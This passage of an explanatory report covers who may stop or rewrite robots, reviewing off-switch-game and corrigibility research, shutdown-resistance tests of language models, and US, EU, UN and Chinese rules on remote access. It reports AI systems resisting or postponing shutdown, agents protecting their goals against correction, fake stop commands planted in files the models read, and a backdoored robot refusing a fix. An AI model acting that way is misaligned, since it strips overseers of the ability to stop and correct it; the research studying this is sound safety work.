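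The size of the fund would depend on what it covered. Two years of the relaunched Moxie service, at $348 a year, would cost $696, nearly as much as the $799 robot. That fee also paid for new features, so keeping the existing service running should cost less. A fund for only a final update, a tested home server and a few months of operation would be smaller still, and would have covered most of what Moxie's owners needed.

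## When a machine should accept an override: the off-switch game

None of the robots described so far could influence whether somebody stopped, rewrote or disabled them. A robot with a capable planner might, because a system that can work out how to finish a task can also work out that a stop command would prevent that. It could ignore the command, block the signal or talk the person out of sending it. AI safety researchers have therefore asked when a machine would have good reason to let people override it.

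### Acting, waiting or switching off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. Let U be the value to the human of the robot's proposed action, with switching off worth 0. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of U, so it values acting at the probability-weighted average, E[U]. Without the human's help, its best choice is to act if E[U] is positive and switch off if it is negative, which gives an expected value of max(E[U], 0).

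A human who judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0.

Suppose a care robot is about to throw away an old container from the fridge. There is a 0.6 chance that the container holds spoiled food, which is worth +10 to throw away, and a 0.4 chance that it holds medicine, which is worth −10 to throw away.

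Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm the human prevents. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the food is spoiled. At 99% confidence, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If a random power cut stopped the robot half the time, whatever the container held, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot in their game has reason to guard against lightning but not against a sensible person with a switch.

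Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful to its owner. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When an intruder may hold the channel

In the original game, the answer always comes from the human, but over a remote connection it might come from someone else. The following extension illustrates this with invented numbers and is not part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis.

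Let q be the chance that an intruder controls the channel through which the robot gets its answer. Acting at once is still worth 2, because the robot doesn't use the channel. If the intruder can only stop the robot, and always does, waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 6 + q × 0 = 6 − 6q

This is more than 2 as long as q is below 2/3. If the intruder can instead substitute an action worth −100, such as serving the medicine as food, waiting is worth

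(1 − q) × 6 + q × (−100) = 6 − 106q

Waiting now wins only while q is below 4/106, or about 0.038.

| What the intruder can do | Value if the intruder holds the channel | Waiting is better while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot every time | 0 | 67% |
| Stop helpful actions and allow harmful ones | −4 | 40% |
| Substitute an action worth −100 | −100 | 3.8% |
| Substitute an action worth −1,000 | −1,000 | 0.4% |

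In this example, the robot should obey a stop-only channel even if an intruder probably controls it, but a 1 in 20 chance of an intruder is too high for it to obey a channel that can rewrite its software. This is a reason to keep the two channels separate. If the same login can send both stop commands and new software, the robot has to distrust the stop commands as much as the updates.

The calculation treats a stop as harmless, but a humanoid may fall when it stops. If every stop lowers the payoff by 5, waiting for an honest human is worth only 4, and the limit for a stop-only intruder drops from 67% to 22%. The calculation also covers only one robot, but an intruder with a shared password could freeze every robot in a hospital at once. Rewritten software can also cause the same harm every day until somebody notices, whereas a substituted action happens once.

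It also assumes that the robot can avoid the intruder by not waiting. But an intruder with root access can replace the robot's software whether or not the robot waits. The limits in the table are therefore more useful to the engineers who decide which channels to build than to the robot, which usually has no good way to estimate q.

### Humans who err and robots with the wrong goal

People press the wrong button, misunderstand what a robot is doing or lie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the fridge example, if the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should still wait if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time.

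A robot that is more confident in its plan has reason to defer only if the human makes far fewer mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel, where the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

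Neth also distinguishes learning the answer from obeying it. If 2% of answers are misleading, waiting for the answer and obeying it is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing the answer but being free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever it heard. A robot like this might ask for permission and then disregard a refusal. Some robots might not ask at all, because a design that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can favour avoiding information that might be misleading.

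A defender of the game can reply that a robot should ignore bad advice, as the car should ignore the toddler. Neth accepts this if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a robot's goals perfectly. Once people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth's objection defeats the claim that uncertainty guarantees obedience, though uncertainty may still make obedience more common.

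Even if the human makes no errors, deferring may not always be the machine's best choice when the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, and a mismatch can crash it. Under the best joint strategy, the assistant does not always ask before running the code. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot learning human values will obey shutdown requests if certain conditions hold, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An owner watching from another building over a delayed video link could easily fail to meet these conditions.

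Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

#### A sign error

The game also fails if the robot is certain of a wrong goal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a large loss as a gain. The robot doesn't know the error is possible. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, it takes an action worth −50 to the human. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no case is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

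Adding a shutdown instruction didn't help. The faulty robot treated it as information about what the human wanted, but its mistaken formula favoured continuing no matter what it learned. When Carey then assumed a robot with a fixed rule to shut down when told, the human could get an average of +0.9. The benefit disappeared if the robot could take a route on which the shutdown instruction was unavailable.

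Carey concludes that a stop should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the robot's whole system of beliefs and goals. A switch that cuts the motor current has this property if the robot cannot reach it or work around it.

### Why a robot might protect its goals

A machine has a further reason to resist an override that rewrites its goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals. Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is speed, and the manufacturer wants to install a goal that also includes pedestrian safety. The robot predicts that the update would make it deliver more slowly, so it judges the update to be a loss. It would do so even if it knew that the manufacturer had always meant it to care about pedestrians.

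Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. It must tolerate attempts to stop or alter it and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new agents it creates must be correctable too.

They examined the researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal for removing the incentive. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent's scoring rule credits the agent with the value it would have expected without the press. The agent then shuts down when told and won't give up anything to stop anyone from pressing the button.

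This rule fails in two ways. An agent that writes control software for construction machines would not give up even a little of its score to make those machines obey the button, because the credit makes up for any loss from a failed shutdown. The rule can also reward an agent for pressing its own button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the credit for being shut down is 10 and building the device is also worth 10.

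Soares and colleagues wrote that they had no complete solution. Their argument is about agents that consistently maximise a score, which present robots may not do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an opposing view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that corrigibility could be self-correcting. If training rewards accepting correction, a roughly corrigible system may help people make it more corrigible. No result has settled which view is right, and the answer may depend on how a company trains its models.

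#### Thornley's proposal

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different way to remove the incentive, which is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a robot would prefer a good hour of work to a bad hour, but would have no preference between working for one hour and working for five. It would therefore have no reason to spend effort delaying a shutdown or causing one.

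Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this idea to train agents in small simulated grids where agents collect coins. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for usefulness and for neutrality about how long they run. But this measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. Thorstad gives the example of a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

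The proposal also seems to deal better with stopping robots than with rewriting them. A rewritten robot may run for as long as before, so indifference to how long it runs would not by itself make it accept new goals. The manufacturer could get around this by stopping the robot and installing the software while it is off.

Thorstad doubts that the underlying problem is as serious as its theorists suggest, because a robot that cares at all about people's wishes should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful, much as the robot in the off-switch game does. Some language models have nevertheless resisted shutdown in tests. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, one did so while controlling a physical robot dog. However, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the behaviour in one virtual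 test to unclear instructions. Thorstad's argument also depends on the robot believing that the request is genuine.

### Obeying and authenticating

A robot that obeys every override will obey an intruder, but one that judges overrides for itself may refuse a valid one. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) measured both failures in seven AI models working on programming tasks. The researchers sent the models genuine stop requests and hid fake ones in files and search results that the models read as they worked. They then repeated the genuine requests, this time giving the models a tool to check the sender's digital signature.

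| Model | Did not obey a genuine stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake stop, no signature check | Did not obey a genuine stop, signature check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 | 8.5% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 | 3.9% |
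| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 | 11.7% |

Without a signature check, most models did well either at obeying genuine requests or at rejecting fake ones, but not both. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the fakes, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the fakes but ignored almost half of the genuine requests. The signature check greatly reduced disobedience in six of the seven models. Disobedience rose slightly in the seventh, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but this could be chance.

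Some models refused even after the check had confirmed the sender. In another test, based on real conversations with software developers, the models failed to obey only 1.4% of genuine requests, but about 61% of those failures came after a successful check. In one programming task, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was valid and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. A delay like that is harmless in a programming task, but it could let a robot hand someone the wrong medicine.

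These were software agents. On a robot, a stop command can bypass the AI model and go straight to the circuit that controls motor power. The extended game supports this design, because a false stop usually does little harm compared with a hijacked robot that keeps moving. The circuit could still check a signature on remote commands to keep vandals from stopping the robot.

Rewriting is harder because the robot needs strong protection against false commands, and a signature proves only that the sender holds the key. Suppose a government forces a manufacturer to sign new instructions that tell care robots to conceal medication errors. A robot that judged the instructions by their content might refuse them, and its patients would be safer. But a robot whose model already contained a hidden trigger might refuse a correctly signed update removing it, and could give an equally convincing reason.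 The owner could not tell from the refusal alone whether the update or the robot was at fault.

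## What laws and standards require of remote access to robots

The United States has barred most new robot models made abroad to guard against hostile control. The European Union instead regulates how manufacturers build and maintain robots, wherever the robots are made.

### The American listing of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Almost every product that emits radio waves needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it, and equipment on the list cannot get that authorisation. The FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the FCC cannot change the list on its own and must follow national security agencies' determinations.

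A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent its determination the day before. The FCC's public notice (2026) gives two grounds, dependence on foreign supply chains and the risk of cyberattack. The agencies warned that hostile parties could use the data robots collect to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots".

Their evidence included a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The access exposed camera feeds and maps of interiors, which is consistent with the flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums. The case is good evidence that outsiders can take over a fleet, but not that a manufacturer or a government has done so.

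#### Which robots it covers

Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* gives the full definition, which covers a mobile machine that moves on the ground and works at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or its own sensors. The machine must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote commands. The software can run on the robot or on a server, and it includes AI model weights.

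Humanoids, robot dogs, household vacuums and mowers fit this definition. On 20 August, the FCC added that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses, may be covered even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

The speed threshold is a poor measure of the danger of remote control. At 100 kilobits per second, half the threshold, a 100-byte movement command takes 8 milliseconds to send. A robot with a link that slow would fall outside the listing, but a stranger could still drive it. The threshold makes more sense for surveillance, because live video needs a faster connection.

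The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, medical devices, aircraft, underwater vehicles, rail vehicles and connected road vehicles. The Commerce Department has a separate rule for connected vehicles with links to China or Russia, but it covers only vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the FCC's exclusion applies to vehicles of any weight. City buses like those Ruter tested in Norway therefore fall outside both rules, although Commerce has said it will address commercial vehicles separately.

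A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the federal Buy American rules. The company must manufacture it in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio with $10,000 of components, including $7,000 of American ones, would qualify through 2028 but not in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, Sidley notes, but where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software doesn't matter.

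#### New models, old models and approvals

The listing applies only to new models. Companies can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, owners can keep using their robots, and federal agencies can buy and use robots as before. A model with known security flaws can therefore stay on sale, while a more secure successor from the same factory needs special approval to be sold.

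That approval comes from the Department of War, the current name for the US defence department. According to Sidley, a foreign manufacturer's application must include details of its ownership, its suppliers, and the countries where it designed the robot and wrote the onboard software. It must also include a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. An officer of the company has to certify the application, and the department's decision is final. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

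The FCC (2026) announced the first approval on 9 September, for four robot models from the Swedish company Husqvarna. The Indian manufacturer ANSCER received approval on 18 September. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, neither approval has an end date, but each depends on the company keeping to its production plan. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that five more robot companies, four American and one South Korean, had approvals by late October. Some of these approvals cover whole families of robots.

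The average review has fallen from 40 days to 24, and 71 companies had received approvals by late November, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). That total also includes makers of drones, routers and power inverters, which are subject to similar listings. The FCC says these companies have together promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs.

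On 28 October, President Trump formally found that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which may lead to trade restrictions. The finding imposed no tariffs or quotas but started negotiations, and officials must report on them by about 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

### The waiver for software updates

The listing nearly blocked even security patches for robots already in people's homes. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred companies from using the normal procedures to change authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List.

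The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that bar on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, robots authorised before 28 July may receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. The waiver mentions updates that fix vulnerabilities, keep a robot working or make it compatible with a new operating system. It is less clear whether the waiver covers a new AI model that gives a robot new skills.

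Manufacturers deliver security fixes through the same connection that the agencies fear. Blocking updates protects owners from a hostile manufacturer but leaves flaws unpatched for other attackers to exploit. The FCC chose to keep the connection open, which is reasonable because researchers have found many flaws and there is little evidence of manufacturers attacking their own customers.

The waiver lets a manufacturer that the government considers too risky to sell new robots keep changing the software on those it has already sold, but it does not make the update channel safer. Many of the updates it allows require no filing with the FCC, and the waiver does not require an outside inspection of the code. The FCC's ordinary conditions concern a device's characteristics as radio equipment, so a harmful update that did not affect the radio could pass as a routine change.

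The general waiver does not cover hardware changes, and robots made under an old authorisation must be identical to the model that received it. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports one exception, from 22 October, which lets the chipmaker Intel alter the guided vehicles in its factories for a year. The FCC kept the nature of those changes confidential. A manufacturer would also need an exception to add a circuit that prevents remote commands from cancelling a mower's emergency stop.

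Companies can keep selling the old models, so someone who buys one in December 2028 is sure of only a few weeks of updates before the waiver expires in 2029. The FCC will probably extend it. In May 2026 the agency extended the waivers for drones and routers, which were due to expire in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*. It has also proposed turning some waivers into permanent rules, but until it does, owners depend on temporary exceptions.

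### National security and protectionism

The listing names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. The security argument for such a ban is stronger than the evidence from past incidents suggests. A laboratory that can find a shared password in a robot still cannot determine how the manufacturer would respond if its government ordered it to attack. Its tests also cover only the software it received, which the next update can replace. If the danger is a government's power over a manufacturer, it makes sense to consider which government has that power.

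The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* argues that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment once was, which matters because a few thousand robots are much easier to replace than millions.

The same article acknowledges that the ban is also industrial policy and creates "a protected commercial market" for American manufacturers. The conditions for approval support the charge of protectionism. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* notes that a company can lose its exemption if it doesn't follow its production plan. Breaking that plan, for example by hiring fewer Americans than promised, does not make the company's robots easier to hijack. Representative Elise Stefanik praised the measure for its effect on American industry in statements that the FCC collected.

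Domestic production reduces the risk that a foreign government will cut off the supply of robots or spare parts, but it does much less to prevent remote control, which depends on who holds the signing keys and runs the servers. A Chinese-owned company could build robots in Texas from mostly American parts and escape the listing, even if engineers in China could log in to every one. Yet a European robot with no remote login would need approval. The Commerce Department's vehicle rule fits the threat better because it is based on links to particular countries.

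A robot's country of origin is also a poor measure of its ordinary security. The fleet-wide flaws at Unitree and Yarbo came from shared secrets and missing permission checks, mistakes a company in any country can make. Shark is an American brand, and the flaw that exposed its vacuums was in its cloud permissions, so making them elsewhere would not have fixed it. An origin rule may be justified for robots near power plants or military bases, but it cannot replace requirements for how every robot handles remote access.

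### What European law requires

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most products that connect to a network or another device. Its main duties apply to products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027. The Act also covers remote data processing if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. So a robot's cloud planner is covered if the robot's manufacturer developed it, but a general-purpose model bought from another company may not be.

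Manufacturers must protect their products against unauthorised access and ship them with secure default settings. A hidden login with one password for every robot would be very hard to reconcile with these duties. Manufacturers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which must install automatically by default where appropriate. Users must have a clear way to turn off automatic installation and be able to postpone updates.

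Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new functions. This would help owners like the Yarbo customers who had to accept changes in how their mowers drove along with the security fixes.

The Act requires a product to protect its commands, programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. Read literally, this would forbid a manufacturer from secretly altering a robot. But the manufacturer could obtain general authorisation through its terms of use, and because the Act favours automatic updates, regulators are unlikely to demand consent to each change. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the requirement applies.

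The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A company that is about to close must inform the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. The Act does not require the company to keep its servers running, so Moxie's owners would have received a warning, but their robots would still have stopped working.

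Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reporting duty covers even products sold before the Act's main requirements take effect.

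A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Most of the serious robot flaws known so far were found by researchers who tested their own machines or had permission. Those discoveries alone would not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, even if thousands of robots were vulnerable.

#### The Machinery Regulation

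From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces its machinery directive. The regulation deals with physical danger and excludes many household appliances that other EU rules cover, probably including most robot vacuums.

The regulation requires that connecting a remote device to a machine not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, including intervention by a support engineer.

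The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. Manufacturers must also keep a record of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. National authorities can request this record to check that the machine complies, but the regulation does not give owners the same right.

Most machines need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, and that stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it. A mower would be difficult to defend under this rule if a remote command could cancel its emergency stop. The stop also must not create additional risks. ISO 25785-1, which is still being drafted, has yet to settle what that means for a robot that falls over without power.

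For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation limits what a remote supervisor may do through the required supervisory function. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This is much narrower than root access, but the rule covers only the supervisory function and does not forbid a manufacturer from keeping a separate channel for updates or diagnostics.

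The regulation is weaker on software changes after sale. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. A digital change can qualify, but only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures. Monthly replacements of a robot's AI model may therefore not qualify if the manufacturer planned them, although the robot still has to be safe. Different software installed by an independent workshop is more likely to qualify.

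#### The Data Act

The Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives people who own, rent or lease a connected product a right to the data it generates. Before the sale, the seller must explain what kind of data the product can generate, whether it does so continuously, and whether it stores the data on the device or on a server. Connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must make the data directly accessible to the user where this is relevant and technically feasible.

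An owner could use these rights to obtain a robot's readily available logs after an accident, or to have them sent to an independent repairer. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the robot's non-personal data. But the Act concerns information leaving the robot and gives the owner no right to refuse commands sent to it.

### UN rules for vehicle software

Road vehicles have the most developed rules for remote software changes. Two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates, entered into force in January 2021. The EU has applied them to all new vehicles in the main categories since July 2024. The regulations do not cover humanoids or household robots, but a regulator could adapt much of their content for them.

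R155 requires an approval authority to examine the manufacturer's organisation as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that it can manage cyber risks during development, production and the years after production, and its certificate lasts at most three years. It must monitor its vehicles for attacks, be able to analyse both attempted and successful ones, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers. An honest company would therefore have to guard against its own employees, but the list does not solve the problem of abuse by the company itself, whether by choice or under orders.

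R156 requires a similar system for managing updates. The manufacturer must protect each update against tampering, record which software versions are on its vehicles, and check whether a change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation, because the duty applies even to changes the manufacturer planned.

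The vehicle must have enough power to finish installing an over-the-air update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user the purpose of the update, what functions it will change and how long it will take. The vehicle must prevent installation while driving if this could be dangerous.

The user has a right to this information but no general right to refuse the update. The rules also do not prevent a manufacturer from making a harmful change and describing it inaccurately.

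### China's standards framework

In February 2026, a standardisation committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. The framework is a plan for writing standards in six areas: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety and ethics. It does not by itself require manufacturers to disclose remote logins or give owners control over updates. Its effect will depend on what the individual standards say and whether regulators make them mandatory.

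China's 2021 cybersecurity regulations, which cover connected robots, require manufacturers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Critics fear that the state could exploit a flaw before the manufacturer fixes it. The EU's 24-hour reporting rule has drawn a similar objection, though it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Under both rules, officials may learn how to access a robot before its owner learns of the flaw.

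### How the requirements compare

| Rules | Disclosure of remote access | Owner consent | Logs | Local stop | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC listing and waiver | None to owners | None | None | None | No minimum; updates allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security information, but no explicit list of remote logins | Opt-out from automatic security updates; protection against changes the user has not authorised | Access and changes, with a user opt-out | None | Usually at least five years, with the end date given at purchase |
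| Machinery Regulation | Safety software must be identifiable | None for updates | Interventions and safety software versions | Required on most machines | None |
| Data Act | What data the product generates and where it is stored | Contract needed to use non-personal data | Access to readily available data | None | None |
| UN R155 and R156 | Notice of each over-the-air update | Notice, but no general right to refuse | Attack monitoring and software versions | None in these two regulations | No fixed number of years |
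| China's 2026 framework | Depends on later standards | Depends on later standards | Depends on later standards | Depends on later standards | Depends on later standards |

A factory robot sold in the EU in 2028 will have to meet all of the first three European rules, which together protect its owner considerably more than any one of them does alone. The FCC listing gives an American buyer of the same robot none of these protections, though the buyer may still get some of them if the manufacturer sells one design in both markets.

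None of the rules in the table requires a manufacturer to tell an owner that a government has ordered it to override a robot. None gives the owner a right to notice and an independent appeal before the manufacturer disables a working robot in a contract dispute. Other contract or consumer laws may help the owner, but usually only after the override.

Except for road vehicles, laws and standards also cover changes in behaviour poorly. A manufacturer that replaces a home robot's model or instructions does not have to describe how the robot's behaviour will change or offer a way to return to the old version. The security rules apply if the change makes the robot vulnerable to attack, and the machinery rules apply if it makes a machine dangerous, but neither covers a change that only makes the robot less friendly, less useful or more obedient to its manufacturer.

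The Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure and easy way for users to delete their data permanently, but none of these rules specifically requires a robot to keep a record of allergies or forbidden rooms through a reset. They also do not require manufacturers to provide an offline mode or a replacement server when support ends.

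## Who should hold the authority to stop, steer or rewrite a robot

Existing laws set many requirements for how manufacturers must protect remote access to robots, but far fewer for who may use it. The manufacturer, the owner or operator, the person beside the robot, the police or a regulator, and an independent trustee all have a plausible claim to this authority, though each is suited to giving only some commands and poorly suited to giving others.

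### The candidates

The manufacturer knows the machine best. It can compare accidents across thousands of units, keep staff on duty around the clock and write software fixes, which usually nobody else can do. It may also use that position for its own benefit, for example by disabling a robot to win a dispute or erasing evidence of its liability. Its main handicap is distance, since an engineer on another continent may not know that the robot is supporting a patient's weight. The manufacturer may also be slow to answer, as San Francisco's dispatchers found when they called Waymo during the power cut.

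Owners have a claim to this authority because they chose the robot's job, live with the results and know its surroundings. A nursing home, for example, knows which corridor must stay clear and which resident panics when a machine speaks. But the robot may affect someone else more than its owner. A landlord could watch a tenant through its cameras, and a violent partner could steer it remotely to frighten someone. Owners may also be asleep or travelling when the robot needs to be stopped, and they rarely understand software. If a hospital owns a robot and a contractor operates it, the two may send contradictory commands, so their contract should settle whose command prevails.

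The person beside the robot can act within a second and may be the one about to get hurt, so nobody has a better claim to a stop button. Some people will misuse it. Teenagers may stop delivery robots for fun, and a hospital visitor may stop one without knowing that it is carrying blood to an operating theatre. Someone pinned under a robot may be unable to reach the button. Being nearby does not justify letting a stranger steer the robot or change its software.

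Police and regulators can act when the owner and the manufacturer both want a dangerous robot to keep running. A government could also abuse this power to freeze a newspaper's delivery robots or look into a home without a warrant. Police need minutes to arrive and cannot know how every model behaves when it stops. A regulator is even slower because it needs evidence, but it can order the same repair from every manufacturer that used a faulty part.

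A trustee could be a foundation or testing laboratory that holds one of the keys needed to approve an update. It has no robots to sell and could outlast a bankrupt manufacturer. But if it depends on manufacturers' fees, it may come to approve whatever they send. Its keys would also attract thieves. Reviewing a new AI model takes days at least, so a trustee can help control rewriting but is too slow to stop a robot that is about to drop someone.

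### Should governments have a key?

A well-known argument against giving governments a technical key comes from a dispute over encrypted data. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined American and British demands that companies guarantee police access to encrypted messages and phones. It was written by 15 computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied a similar proposal in 1997.

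Their main objection was that stored keys attract attackers, because anyone who steals them can open everything the police can. Organisations normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted fast access, which makes both precautions impractical. Guaranteed access would also make systems more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. Companies would have to keep keys that they now delete after each conversation, so one theft could expose years of old messages.

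Abelson and colleagues cited real cases. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the official wiretapping function in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the function, which came with an upgrade in 2003, and it lacked the auditing tools that would have revealed its use. The wiretaps ran for ten months and were discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive. In Italy, insiders at the phone company Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

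Much of this applies to robots. A stolen key is more dangerous if the thief can use it to move machines, and the Greek case shows how an update can install a means of access that the customer never ordered. The paper's questions about borders are just as hard for robots. If a German hospital uses a robot made by a Chinese company, either government might demand a key, and neither would want the other to have one.

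The paper also warns that with modern encryption, an outsider who holds the key can forge messages as well as read them. A police force with a manufacturer's key could steer a robot and leave a record that made the manufacturer appear responsible.

The argument about old messages hardly applies, because a stop command contains no secret worth stealing years later. A stop is also hard to hide, because everyone in the room notices when a robot freezes. The Greek wiretaps lasted because nobody noticed them, and someone who used a steering key only to turn a robot's cameras might also go unnoticed for much longer than someone who stopped the robot.

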